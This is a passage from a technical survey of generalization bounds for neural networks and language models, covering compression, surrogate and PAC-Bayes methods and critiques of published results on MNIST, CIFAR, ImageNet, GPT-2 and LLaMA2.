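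Encoding the choice of compression settings hardly loosens the bound. For their bounds without data-dependent priors, Lotfi and colleagues list 4 learning rates, 18 subspace dimensions, 5 numbers of quantization levels and 2 ways of starting the quantization, although they did not try every value on every dataset. Specifying one of these 720 combinations takes 10 bits, which raises the complexity term for the MNIST classifier by only 0.0002. The experimenter can therefore compute the bound for all 720 networks and report the lowest.

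Some choices, such as the architecture, are harder to count. This classifier uses LeNet-5, which came out of research on handwritten digits, so its design was not strictly independent of such data. But picking one architecture from a million takes only 20 bits, so counting this choice would probably change little.

### The compressed network and the deployed one

The guarantee applies to the network that the decoder rebuilds, but people usually deploy a network that has not been compressed this much. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that nothing generally controls how the two networks are related, so a tight bound for one need not imply anything about the other. Lotfi and colleagues also leave this question open. The difference is especially large in their method because they train a separate network in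 a random subspace instead of compressing a finished one.

The Occam bound is uninformative when applied directly to the original network. An uncompressed LeNet-5 takes about 13.8 million bits, which gives a complexity term of 8.9, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

Early work used noise stability, the tendency of a trained network to keep its output when noise disturbs its layers. *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) used this property to show that a network could be compressed. According to Bazinet and colleagues, stability was measured on the original network, but the bound applied to the compressed one. *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network* (Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura, 2020) transferred the guarantee to the original network by limiting the capacity of the set of possible differences between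 original and compressed networks. Bazinet and colleagues say this bound depends on constants that nobody can compute, so it doesn't produce a number for a particular network.

### Measuring disagreement with a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues obtain such a number by comparing the two networks on fresh inputs. Call the deployed network f and the short one, the surrogate, h. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two networks disagree. Therefore

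R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)].

A compression bound limits the first term. To limit the second, Bazinet and colleagues run both networks on m inputs that neither has trained on and count the disagreements, which requires no labels. Since both networks are fixed before this comparison, they can apply the bound for a single fixed classifier, in its exact binomial form, to the disagreement rate. If each of the two limits fails with probability at most δ, their sum is a valid bound with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The method makes no assumptions about the architecture or training of f.

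The surrogates in the table below come from compression. Bazinet and colleagues trained a base network on part of the training data, then trained a small, heavily compressed addition to it on the rest. The bounds hold with 99% confidence.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed network, test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Surrogate, test error | 0.89% | 14.95% |
| Surrogate, bound | 2.45% | 20.15% |
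| Deployed network, bound | 3.45% | 35.06% |

For comparison, a bound based on the size of the weights, which also applies to unmodified networks, gave more than 10⁸ percent on MNIST.

The CIFAR-10 result is loose partly because the method treats every disagreement as a possible error by f. The surrogate h has an error rate about 9 percentage points higher than that of the deployed network f, so the two must disagree on at least 9% of images, and f is often right on those images. With these error rates, the sum R(h) + Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)] is at least 14.95 + 9.11 = 24.06%, however many unlabeled images are available, and lowering this limit requires a more accurate surrogate.

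The code lengths in this experiment are only 0.04 KB on MNIST and 0.03 KB on CIFAR-10, because they exclude the base network. Bazinet and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the compressed addition improved the base network only slightly, if at all. The guarantee therefore comes mostly from testing the base network on data it had not seen. They got their tightest results, 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10, without a compression bound, by training a surrogate on a random subset of the examples and testing it on the others.

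If labels are available, testing the deployed network directly is better still. The MNIST comparison used about 10,800 held-out images. If the deployed network makes errors on them at its usual rate, Langford's bound on its true error is below 0.8%. The surrogate method is most useful when fresh inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive.

Training the surrogate to imitate f on the unlabeled inputs reduces disagreement, but those inputs are then no longer fresh, so the bound has to hold for every possible surrogate. The code length therefore enters twice, once in the limit on the surrogate's loss and once in the limit on disagreement. Bazinet and colleagues tried this with two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify product reviews as positive or negative. The surrogates took about 2 KB each, and the loss could not exceed 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT, whose test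 loss was 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, whose test loss was 0.010.

The best copies of the two models quantized to 4 bits per weight had a disagreement bound of about 2%, so their error rates must be close to those of the originals. But even these copies were too long for a nonvacuous compression bound, and the surrogates short enough for one behaved less like the originals.

### A bound without compression

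Than and Phan propose a bound that needs neither compression nor a surrogate. They divide the input space into K regions and count how many of the n training examples fall into each. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts, K, n, and the chosen confidence. It requires independent examples, a bounded loss, and regions that do not depend on the training set or the network. Increasing K reduces one part of the added term and increases another, so K should be neither very small nor very large.

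For 30 networks trained on ImageNet, with up to 645 million weights, the reported limits on test error are 40% to 56% with 200 randomly placed regions. Regions based on the ImageNet validation images lower the limits by about 10 percentage points. The method needs a lot of data. When Bazinet and colleagues applied it to their smaller datasets, the limits were 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives an error of 90%.

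A more basic problem is that, with the randomly placed regions, the added term doesn't depend on the network, so it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 networks. If the regions divide up only the images, the term doesn't depend on the labels either. The network that Zhang and colleagues fitted to random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8%, so the same term would limit its error on new images to about 41%, but the true error is 99.9% because the labels are random and there are 1,000 classes.

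Than and Phan state their theorem for networks that may depend on the training set, and the random-label network seems to be a counterexample. The error probably comes from a step in their proof that treats the trained network as fixed and averages over possible networks afterwards. Given the trained network, the training examples no longer behave like independent draws, because they helped determine it. The step is sound for a network chosen without the data, but Hoeffding's inequality already covers that case with a much smaller added term. The reported limits are all above the measured test errors, but that does not make them guarantees. A valid bound computed from training data must contain some quantity, such as code length, that distinguishes a network that learned from one that memorized.

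## Bounds for image classifiers and what they explain

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed what they believed were the first nonvacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. Bounds based on capacity alone need at least as many examples as weights. On MNIST, where each image has 784 pixels, a fully connected first layer of 72 units is too large for such bounds because it has over 56,000 weights, close to the number of training images.

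### From two-class digits to ImageNet

Dziugaite and Roy started from a network trained in the usual way, then trained it further to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound. For every weight, gradient descent adjusts a mean and a noise level, as in Hinton and van Camp's method. The prior has the same variance for all weights. The best variance depends on the trained network, which the prior isn't allowed to do, so they fixed a list of candidate variances in advance and gave the j-th candidate a share 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability. These shares add up to 1, so the bound holds for all the candidates at once, and they could pick the best one afterwards.

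On a two-class version of MNIST, the bounds on error for several architectures ranged from 16.1% to about 22%. Random guessing has an error rate of 50%, and bounds from held-out data were about 3%. The guarantee covers a stochastic network, which draws new weights for every prediction.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues used standard compression tools instead of training on the bound. They pruned all but 1.5% of the 431,000 weights of a LeNet-5 and coded the remaining weights with 4-bit pointers, which took 8.1 KB. Because the network tolerated some noise in these weights, they could save 1.9 KB, as in bits-back coding. The resulting 6.2 KB gave an error bound of 46% on ordinary ten-class MNIST. For ImageNet, they compressed MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, to 350 KB. It classified 65% of the training images correctly,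 and its error bound was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for guessing.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated what a useful bound would require. Their example is an ImageNet network with 90% training accuracy, 70% test accuracy and a 30 KB description. The KL form of the Occam bound would limit its error to at most about 32%, close to the actual 30%.

Lotfi and colleagues replaced pruning with random subspace coding. To check that this made the difference, they also ran their method with pruning in its place:

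| Dataset | Guessing | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, pruning | Lotfi and colleagues, subspace | Length of the subspace code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46% | 47.9% | 11.6% | 0.38 KB |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 58.2% | 1.2 KB |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 4.1 KB |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | | 93.5% | 46.3 KB |

The paper's text also gives 94.1% for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, pruning more than about half the weights reduced accuracy sharply, so the pruned description was still 57.8 KB long.

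The KL form can also be used to calculate the training error from a bound and a code length. This error is about 4% on MNIST, about a third on CIFAR-10 and more than 70% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network's description is less than a seventh as long as MobileNet's, but the bound fell by only three points because the network fits its training images much worse. The networks with the best bounds are therefore too inaccurate for practical use.

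### Results since 2022

Lotfi and colleagues published nonvacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10 three years before García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) claimed the first ones in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*. The later paper's main contributions are tighter formulas and a way to include the bound in the training objective, even for the classification error itself, which has no useful gradient.

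The lowest recent numbers for networks trained from scratch come from Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They certify a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, at 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100. Their method doesn't use compression. They split the training set into five parts, train a network on four of them and keep the fifth as fresh data. The bound on the network trained on all the data then adds up three error rates, shown here for CIFAR-10:

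- A nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the images with the most similar last-layer activations, is wrong on 5.7% of the fresh images.
- This classifier disagrees with the four-part network on 1.8% of them.
- The four-part network disagrees with the full network on 1.2% of a separate set of unlabeled images.

Allowances for sampling error account for the rest of the 12.4%. The nearest-neighbor step makes the bound looser, because one could use the fifth part's labels to bound the four-part network's error directly. The step is meant to measure how well the network's internal representation separates the classes.

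Göring and colleagues know of no earlier nonvacuous bounds for CIFAR-100. Lotfi and colleagues had already obtained a bound of 94.6%, below the 99% error of random guessing, so the claim can hold only for unmodified networks with deterministic predictions. In Göring and colleagues' comparison, the compression bound for CIFAR-10 is still 58.2%. Bounds have improved since then through the use of held-out data rather than shorter codes.

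### Changing the data or the network

A limit of 58.2% is of little use for deploying a classifier. Bounds this loose can still be informative if they track generalization when an experimenter changes one thing at a time. Lotfi and colleagues ran several such comparisons.

In the first experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on CIFAR-10. Each had about 500,000 weights, and both used the same quantization settings and a range of subspace dimensions. The convolutional network had a shorter description for a given fit, and its generalization bound was lower, in line with its better performance in practice. Its filters make use of the relationships between neighboring pixels. When they shuffled the pixels, the convolutional network became much harder to compress, and its bound rose above that of the fully connected network. Shuffling did not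 hurt the fully connected network because it makes no use of the pixels' arrangement.

They then shuffled the labels, and every bound was 100%, whatever the subspace dimension. Neither network could fit the shuffled labels in a small subspace, and when the subspace was large enough to fit them, the description was longer than the list of labels, as the counting argument requires. Zhou and colleagues had found a weaker version of this effect with pruning. They trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. Removing half the weights barely reduced training accuracy in any of the networks, but under heavier pruning, the networks with more random labels deteriorated faster.

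The rotation test compared two networks with about 1.45 million weights each, only one of which had a built-in eightfold rotational symmetry. On 12,000 rotated MNIST digits, the symmetric network was easier to compress and had a smaller generalization bound. This advantage disappeared on ordinary upright digits. A built-in symmetry therefore shortens the description only if the data have the same symmetry.

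For transfer learning, they started from a network trained on another dataset and described only the changes:

| Target dataset | Bound from scratch | Starting point | Bound with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | House numbers (SVHN) | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 32.8% | CIFAR-10 | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | ImageNet | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | ImageNet | 81.3% |

The networks pretrained on ImageNet were larger than those trained from scratch, but the description of the changes was shorter, at 1.0 KB instead of 1.2 KB for CIFAR-10. The guarantee does not explain how the network learned its features from ImageNet.

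The last comparison tested whether networks generalize because of the randomness in stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Full-batch training uses all the examples at every step.

| Network and dataset | Stochastic | Full batch, best setting |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 11.6% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 61.4% |

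Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the randomness is not necessary for understanding generalization. The first two rows support this conclusion. The difference in the third row is 3.2 points, while repeated runs of the stochastic method varied by only about 0.5 points. Randomness may therefore still help, although the bound keeps most of its strength without it.

### Priors trained on part of the data

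Lotfi and colleagues got their lowest bounds with data-dependent priors. They used 20%, 50% or 80% of the examples to build the prior and the rest to compute the bound.

| Dataset | Prior fixed before the data | Data-dependent prior | Share used for the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% | 50% |

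In all these cases, the best subspace had dimension zero, so the network trained on the first part of the data did not change. The second part served only as a validation set, and the bound does not explain the learning on the first part.

Lotfi and colleagues make the same point with a two-part code. With a prior fixed in advance, they encode the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels using their best network and its errors in 8.6 KB, or about 70,000 bits, compared with 166,000 bits for encoding the labels directly. A data-dependent prior gives no such saving, because the receiver would first need a network trained on most of the labels.

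Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, found the same pattern in earlier work on noisy-weight networks. They reanalyzed fourteen published results that used data-dependent priors. In thirteen, testing the prior network on the second part of the data would have given a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound. One reason is that these priors allow very little noise around the first network, so the final network can hardly differ from it.

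These bounds are nevertheless valid, and there is a case for using them as certificates. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, practitioners typically reserve 10 to 35% of their data for testing. That is a real loss when labels are scarce. With a PAC-Bayes bound, the second part of the data can both improve the network and support the guarantee.

The update improves the bound only if it reduces the error by more than its description length adds. Suppose the second part has 10,000 examples. Using the square-root form with 95% confidence, the bound for the first network is its error on those examples plus 1.2 percentage points. An update that takes 100 bits to describe raises the added term to 6.0 points, so it must reduce the error by almost five points just to match that bound. If the first network is already good, testing it on the second part without an update usually gives a better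 bound.

### Compressibility as an explanation

Lotfi and colleagues claim that compression alone can explain many generalization properties of neural networks. Their comparisons support a connection between compression and generalization, because shuffling pixels or labels changed the description length in the expected direction while the number of weights stayed the same.

A short description and a low training error guarantee a low error on new data, but a classifier can also generalize without a short description. Lotfi and colleagues make no claim about whether generalization requires one. Nearest-neighbor classifiers, for example, can generalize even though they store all their reference images. Göring and colleagues built one from the features of DINOv2, a large network pretrained on other images. It had a 0.9% error rate on held-out CIFAR-10 images, but writing it out means listing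 tens of thousands of images. A shorter classifier with similar predictions may exist, but good generalization doesn't guarantee one.

The Occam bound also cannot explain why training arrives at networks with short descriptions, because it holds whatever method produced the network. In the subspace experiments, Lotfi and colleagues imposed the short description themselves by letting only a few thousand numbers vary. Their results show that fairly good networks exist in such subspaces, but not that ordinary training, which adjusts every weight, would end up near them.

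Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a related result about the prior. For most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best guarantee any posterior can achieve depends only on how training errors are distributed among networks drawn from the prior. If this distribution were the same for real and random labels, the best guarantees would be too. A good bound on real data therefore means that the prior already gave enough probability to networks that fit such data, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

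For a guarantee of 1.5% on MNIST, a simple version of Catoni's bound requires classifiers with less than 1.65% training error to have a total prior probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹², which corresponds to a codeword of about 37 bits. This number depends heavily on the bound. With the KL form and no training errors, a codeword of 1,300 bits is enough, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻³⁹². A prior that guesses every label independently still falls far short, because its probability of reaching such a low error is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. On this view, the success of compression bounds is evidence that short codes suit real image data, which itself needs an explanation.

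A third problem is that the bounds get worse for large networks, which tend to generalize better. Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of their convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 48. Wider networks compressed to a smaller fraction of their size, but their total description length still grew slowly with width. The best bound came from a network with slightly more weights than training images. Later work with requential coding found that larger language models had shorter descriptions, so the problem may lie with subspace coding. Even in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the network that gave the shortest total description of the labels was larger than the one that gave the best bound.

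### The objection from uniform convergence

A uniform convergence bound limits the gap between training loss and expected loss for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that such bounds can fail even if the class contains only functions that training produces.

They first tested whether a bound falls as the training set grows, a test they consider neglected. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes m, using one example per step, until each network classified 99% of its examples by a fixed margin. The test error fell like m^(−0.43), but two well-known bounds based on the size of the weights rose like m^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more examples to fit. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

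These measurements concern weight sizes, not code lengths. The complexity term of the Occam bound depends on bits per example, so it shrinks as long as the description grows more slowly than the dataset. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) nevertheless counts the bounds of Dziugaite and Roy and of Zhou and colleagues among the uniform convergence bounds that it considers unable to fully explain generalization.

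Nagarajan and Kolter also prove that uniform convergence fails for certain linear classifiers and wide networks. A simple linear example of this kind shows how. Each of n training examples has a label y of +1 or −1. The first coordinate of the input is y·a, where a is a small number with n·a² = 0.5. The other coordinates form a random noise vector of length 1, in vastly more than n dimensions. The classifier's weights are the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. A single step of gradient descent from zero can produce these weights. Below, a positive score means a correct answer.

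| Input | Score from the first coordinate | Score from the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 0.5 | about 1 | 1.5 |
| New example | 0.5 | about 0 | 0.5 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 0.5 | about −1 | −0.5 |

New noise is almost perpendicular to the stored noise, so the classifier gets nearly all new examples right, but it gets every reversed training example wrong. The reversed set is exactly as likely to occur as the original. If training had used the reversed set, it would have produced a classifier that works equally well on new examples but fails on every example in the actual training set. That classifier is also in the class, and the gap between its error on the actual training set and its error on new examples is close to 1. A bound that limits this gap in both directions for the whole class must therefore be close to 1, even though every classifier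 in the class generalizes.

The gap in this example is harmless, because the training error is higher than the true error. Compression bounds limit only the opposite gap, but Nagarajan and Kolter report that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are also usually one-sided, still give nearly vacuous guarantees in their settings. The Occam bound in its square-root form has the same problem because Hoeffding's inequality is the same in both directions, so the complexity term also limits the harmless gap. A classifier with a harmless gap near 1 must have a complexity term near 1, which takes a description of about 2.9 bits per training example. The actual and the reversed training sets are equally likely, so the classifier that we actually trained, whose weights contain the noise of the whole training set, almost certainly needs a description just as long.

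If we set all the noise weights to zero, the remaining weight classifies every example correctly and takes only a few bits to describe, so the Occam bound for this compressed classifier is very tight. Nagarajan and Kolter's objection therefore doesn't apply to the published compression bounds, which cover compressed networks. It does show that we can't always extend such a bound to the network as trained, even if that network generalizes well. Nagarajan and Kolter add that their results don't rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

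### Simplicity bias

Several researchers explain the short descriptions by a simplicity bias, a tendency of neural networks to compute simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this bias in networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a few yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. With seven inputs there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and almost all of them look random, but networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. The researchers weakened this bias by changing the scale of the random weights, and networks trained from those weights did worse on simple tasks. They conclude that the bias has to be strong enough to offset the number of functions, which grows exponentially with complexity.

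The bias can be expressed as a code length. If random weights compute a function f with probability P(f), a code matched to these probabilities describes f in log₂(1/P(f)) bits, regardless of how many weights the network has. This would give a prior that favors good networks and is fixed before seeing the data. It also fits Dziugaite and Roy's hypothesis that training finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearby weights is almost as good. Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that such a prior works for large deep networks. In very wide, fully connected networks with random Gaussian weights, the output becomes insensitive to the input as the number of layers grows, so the functions are simple but useless.

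A bias toward simplicity helps only if real tasks are simple. The "no free lunch" theorems state that all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible labelings. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply that real data are far simpler than a typical labeling and that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity. They found, for example, that even language models with random weights tend to generate simple sequences, and that networks designed for images can compress data from unrelated fields.

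In reply to the classical theory, Wilson combines these ideas to argue that a model can be flexible enough to represent almost anything and still generalize, if it is biased toward simple solutions among those that fit the data. A bound based on the solution's description length then need not loosen as the class of possible functions grows. This answers objections based on the size of the class, but it doesn't remove Nagarajan and Kolter's difficulty, because the solutions in their examples themselves contain the noise of the training set.

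The full-batch results of Lotfi and colleagues are consistent with much of the bias coming from the architecture rather than from random batches. Even with this bias, training from random weights missed a far shorter solution in the parity experiment described earlier. Göring and colleagues deliberately overrode the bias by training six-layer networks to recognize house numbers while penalizing similar internal representations for images of the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell toward the 10% expected from guessing. They take this as evidence that the arrangement of classes inside the network causes generalization. But the penalty may have changed other properties too, including the description length, which they did not measure.

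## Bounds for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token. The Occam bound does not apply directly to this loss. The bound requires independent examples, but each token of a text depends on the tokens before it. It also requires a loss with a fixed range, but this loss grows without limit as the token's probability approaches zero. Language models can also have billions of parameters, which makes it hard to find a short enough description of them.

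### Whole documents as examples

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first nonvacuous bounds for these models. It treats each document as one example and averages the loss over the document's tokens. The theorem assumes that examples are independent, and independently sampled documents meet this assumption no matter how strongly the words within a document depend on one another. The disadvantage is that there are far fewer examples. OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used in the paper, has more than 9 billion tokens but only millions of documents.

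They limit the loss by prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of V tokens:

p_smoothed = (1 − α)·p_model + α/V.

Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so no loss exceeds log₂(V/α) bits. The range between the smallest and largest possible loss is

Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α),

and the square-root term of the Occam bound is multiplied by Δ. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives these values:

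| α | Most that smoothing can add to the loss on a token | Range Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 bits | 22.2 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.15 bits | 18.8 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 15.6 bits |

More smoothing narrows the range but usually raises the training loss. The experimenter can pick the best α after training, as long as the model's description includes the chosen value.

Lotfi and colleagues got a short enough description by training models in a compressed form from the start. Their method, SubLoRA, combines random subspace training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A 768 × 768 weight matrix has about 590,000 entries, while two thin matrices of rank 4 have 6,144 in total. Random subspace training then generates these entries from a shorter vector.

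For the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, the results were:

| Training method | Bound, bits per token | Loss on held-out text, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA alone | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace alone | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Random guessing | 15.62 | |

SubLoRA's bound is 3.5 bits better than guessing, but the model it certifies is poor. Its held-out loss is 6.2 bits higher than the ordinary model's, so it gives the correct token about 1/70 as much probability on geometric average. Lotfi and colleagues report that the SubLoRA model often writes ungrammatical text.

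They also conclude that larger models get better bounds. Four models with 354 to 849 million parameters have bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, compared with 12.12 for the smallest model. These differences are small and don't increase steadily with size, and the bounds on the share of wrongly predicted tokens show no clear trend. The larger models might get better bounds with more tuning, though, because the researchers tuned the settings thoroughly only for the smallest one. Putting the tokens of each training sequence in random order had a clearer effect. It made the bounds worse, and the one on wrongly predicted tokens became vacuous.

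### Counting tokens instead of documents

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the number of documents in the bound with the number of tokens. The argument uses martingales. A martingale is a running total whose expected change at each step, given everything before it, is zero. One example is a gambler's total winnings over a series of fair games. The games are not independent, because the gambler sets each stake after seeing the earlier results. Azuma's inequality shows that a large total is unlikely if the stakes are limited, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples.

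For a language model with fixed weights, the "gain" at each position is the expected loss over all possible next tokens, given the actual text so far, minus the loss on the token that actually came next. Dividing the failure probability among codewords, as in the Occam bound, then gives a guarantee for all models at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average expected loss on a redrawn next token ≤ training loss + Δ̂·√((L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

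where n is the number of tokens and Δ̂ is the root mean square of the loss ranges. The ranges can differ because an extra output of the network sets α separately for each token.

With billions of tokens, the bound tolerates much longer descriptions. A GPT-2 that used Monarch matrices, a structured form of weight matrix with fewer free numbers, had a bound of 7.65 bits without any random subspace, compared with 10.49 for SubLoRA. Quantizing existing models after ordinary training worked about as well:

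| Model | Text | Bound, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | OpenWebText | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Amber | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The first nonvacuous bounds for models that people use in practice and that write good text were for Meta's LLaMA2 models. The models were stored at 2 bits per weight, and the bounds used the Amber collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

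The LLaMA2 bounds get worse with model size because the description length grows from 14 billion bits for the smallest model to 140 billion for the largest. If the range of the loss is about 18 bits, the complexity term grows from 1.1 to 3.6 bits per token. The largest model predicts text better than the smallest, but by less than the 2.5 bits per token added to the complexity term.

Lotfi and colleagues didn't know which texts LLaMA2 was trained on, but the theorem still holds because it covers every model that has a codeword. If a model had not been trained on any of the Amber dataset, the code length would be unnecessary, because the bound for a single fixed model would apply.

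To interpret GPT-2's bound of 7.6 bits, they compared it with bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the same few tokens elsewhere. The best Markov chain used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. With four previous tokens, the table of counts became so long that the bound rose to 22.4 bits, worse than guessing. A GPT-2 that could see only four previous tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits. A table of token pairs can therefore roughly match SubLoRA's bound of 10.49 bits, but not the 7.6-bit bound.

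### A bound for compute-optimal training

Azuma's inequality allows for the full range of the loss at every token, although the loss usually varies much less. Finzi and colleagues replaced it with an inequality that uses the measured variation, in the tradition of David Freedman's work on martingales. They applied it to compute-optimal training, which uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Their bound measures loss in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.44 bits):

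loss on redrawn tokens ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantization gap.

The left side refers to the quantized and smoothed model, while the training loss on the right is that of the original. C is the description length per training token,

C = (N/D)·b·ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ)/D,

for N parameters at b bits each and D training tokens. K is a grid of values used in computing Σ. With 1,000 grid points and billions of tokens, the last part of C is negligible.

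The term C ln V comes from the worst-case loss, which smoothing keeps close to the loss from random guessing. The term √(2C) covers the rest of what smoothing adds to the bound when α is set to about C/(1 + C). Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Finzi and colleagues compare each loss with its average under the model's own predictions, because the ideal reference, the true average over possible next tokens, is unknown. The quantization gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights.

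The paper's example uses V = 50,000, 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per parameter, which gives C = 3 × 0.693/20 = 0.104, rounded to 1/9. The example assumes that Σ and the quantization gap are each about 0.1.

| Term | With the paper's rounding, nats | Without rounding, nats |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Σ√C | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Quantization gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.8 | 1.7 |

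The loss on redrawn tokens is therefore at most about 1.8 nats above the training loss. With a typical training loss of 2 nats, the bound is 3.8 nats per token, compared with about 11 for random guessing. Using Azuma's inequality instead would raise the 1.12 nats in the first row to at least ln V × √(C/2), which is 2.5 nats.

Finzi and colleagues quantized the Pythia language models to 4 bits with GPTQ and computed bounds at 99% confidence. They left out the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, because it failed to quantize properly. For the remaining models, the bound on the loss fell along with the training loss as the models grew. The quantization gap also fell, as did Σ, which roughly followed 0.27 + 8,337·N^(−0.54).

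Those two terms add up to only a fraction of a nat. At 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per parameter, C is 0.139 for a model of any size, and C ln V + √(2C) comes to about 2.0 nats. The certified gap therefore shrinks slightly with scale but can't fall below that. The actual gap is tiny when a model sees each token only once or a few times, so most of the certified gap comes from the bound's looseness.

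The gap vanishes only if the description grows more slowly than the data. Finzi and colleagues found this slower growth when they estimated a model's information content prequentially, but that estimate is not a valid code. It also gave worse bounds than 4-bit quantization over the range of Pythia sizes.

### Guarantees from requential codes

Qiu and colleagues use the same formula with the length of their requential code, which records how a teacher selects training samples from a student model's own output. This code is valid, and the guarantee covers the student. They measured the student's training loss on real text or images.

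They compared it with an idealized 4-bit code for an ordinary model, assuming that rounding to 4 bits adds no error, although real quantization does add some. The requential bound was still lower at 20 tokens per parameter, and it improved with scale for models of up to a billion parameters trained on web text. They report code lengths near 1 bit per parameter in this setting. If Σ is 0.3, the formula gives a gap of about 0.7 nats at 1 bit per parameter and 2.1 nats at 4 bits.

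With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, larger models had a lower test loss and a lower requential bound. The 4-bit code was competitive only for small models. For a model with a billion parameters, the code gives C = 1.39, so C ln V alone is 15 nats, more than the loss from guessing uniformly.

The smallest gap that Qiu and colleagues report is 0.26 nats per character, for a character-level model with 247 million parameters. Its vocabulary has only 96 symbols, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.6 nats, and the gap is not comparable with gaps per word piece. By the formula, smoothing probably accounts for more than half of the 0.26 nats.

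These bounds are certified for the models the researchers trained, but the claim that the gap vanishes with scale is an extrapolation. It assumes that code length per parameter, which fell as a power law in model size across the five largest models, would keep falling this way indefinitely, so that C approaches zero. It also assumes that Σ stays bounded, as the Pythia measurements suggest. Under these assumptions, the gap would close slowly, because √(2C) eventually dominates and halving it requires a fourfold reduction in C.

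Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the complexity terms soon rose faster than it fell, so the bound was lowest after about one pass through the data. They present this as a prediction of gradual overfitting. The bound rises partly because of how it is defined, since the code length can only grow during training while the number of distinct tokens stays fixed. A rising upper bound also doesn't show that the test loss is rising, so the test loss may be lowest at a different point in training.

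### Counting equivalent implementations together

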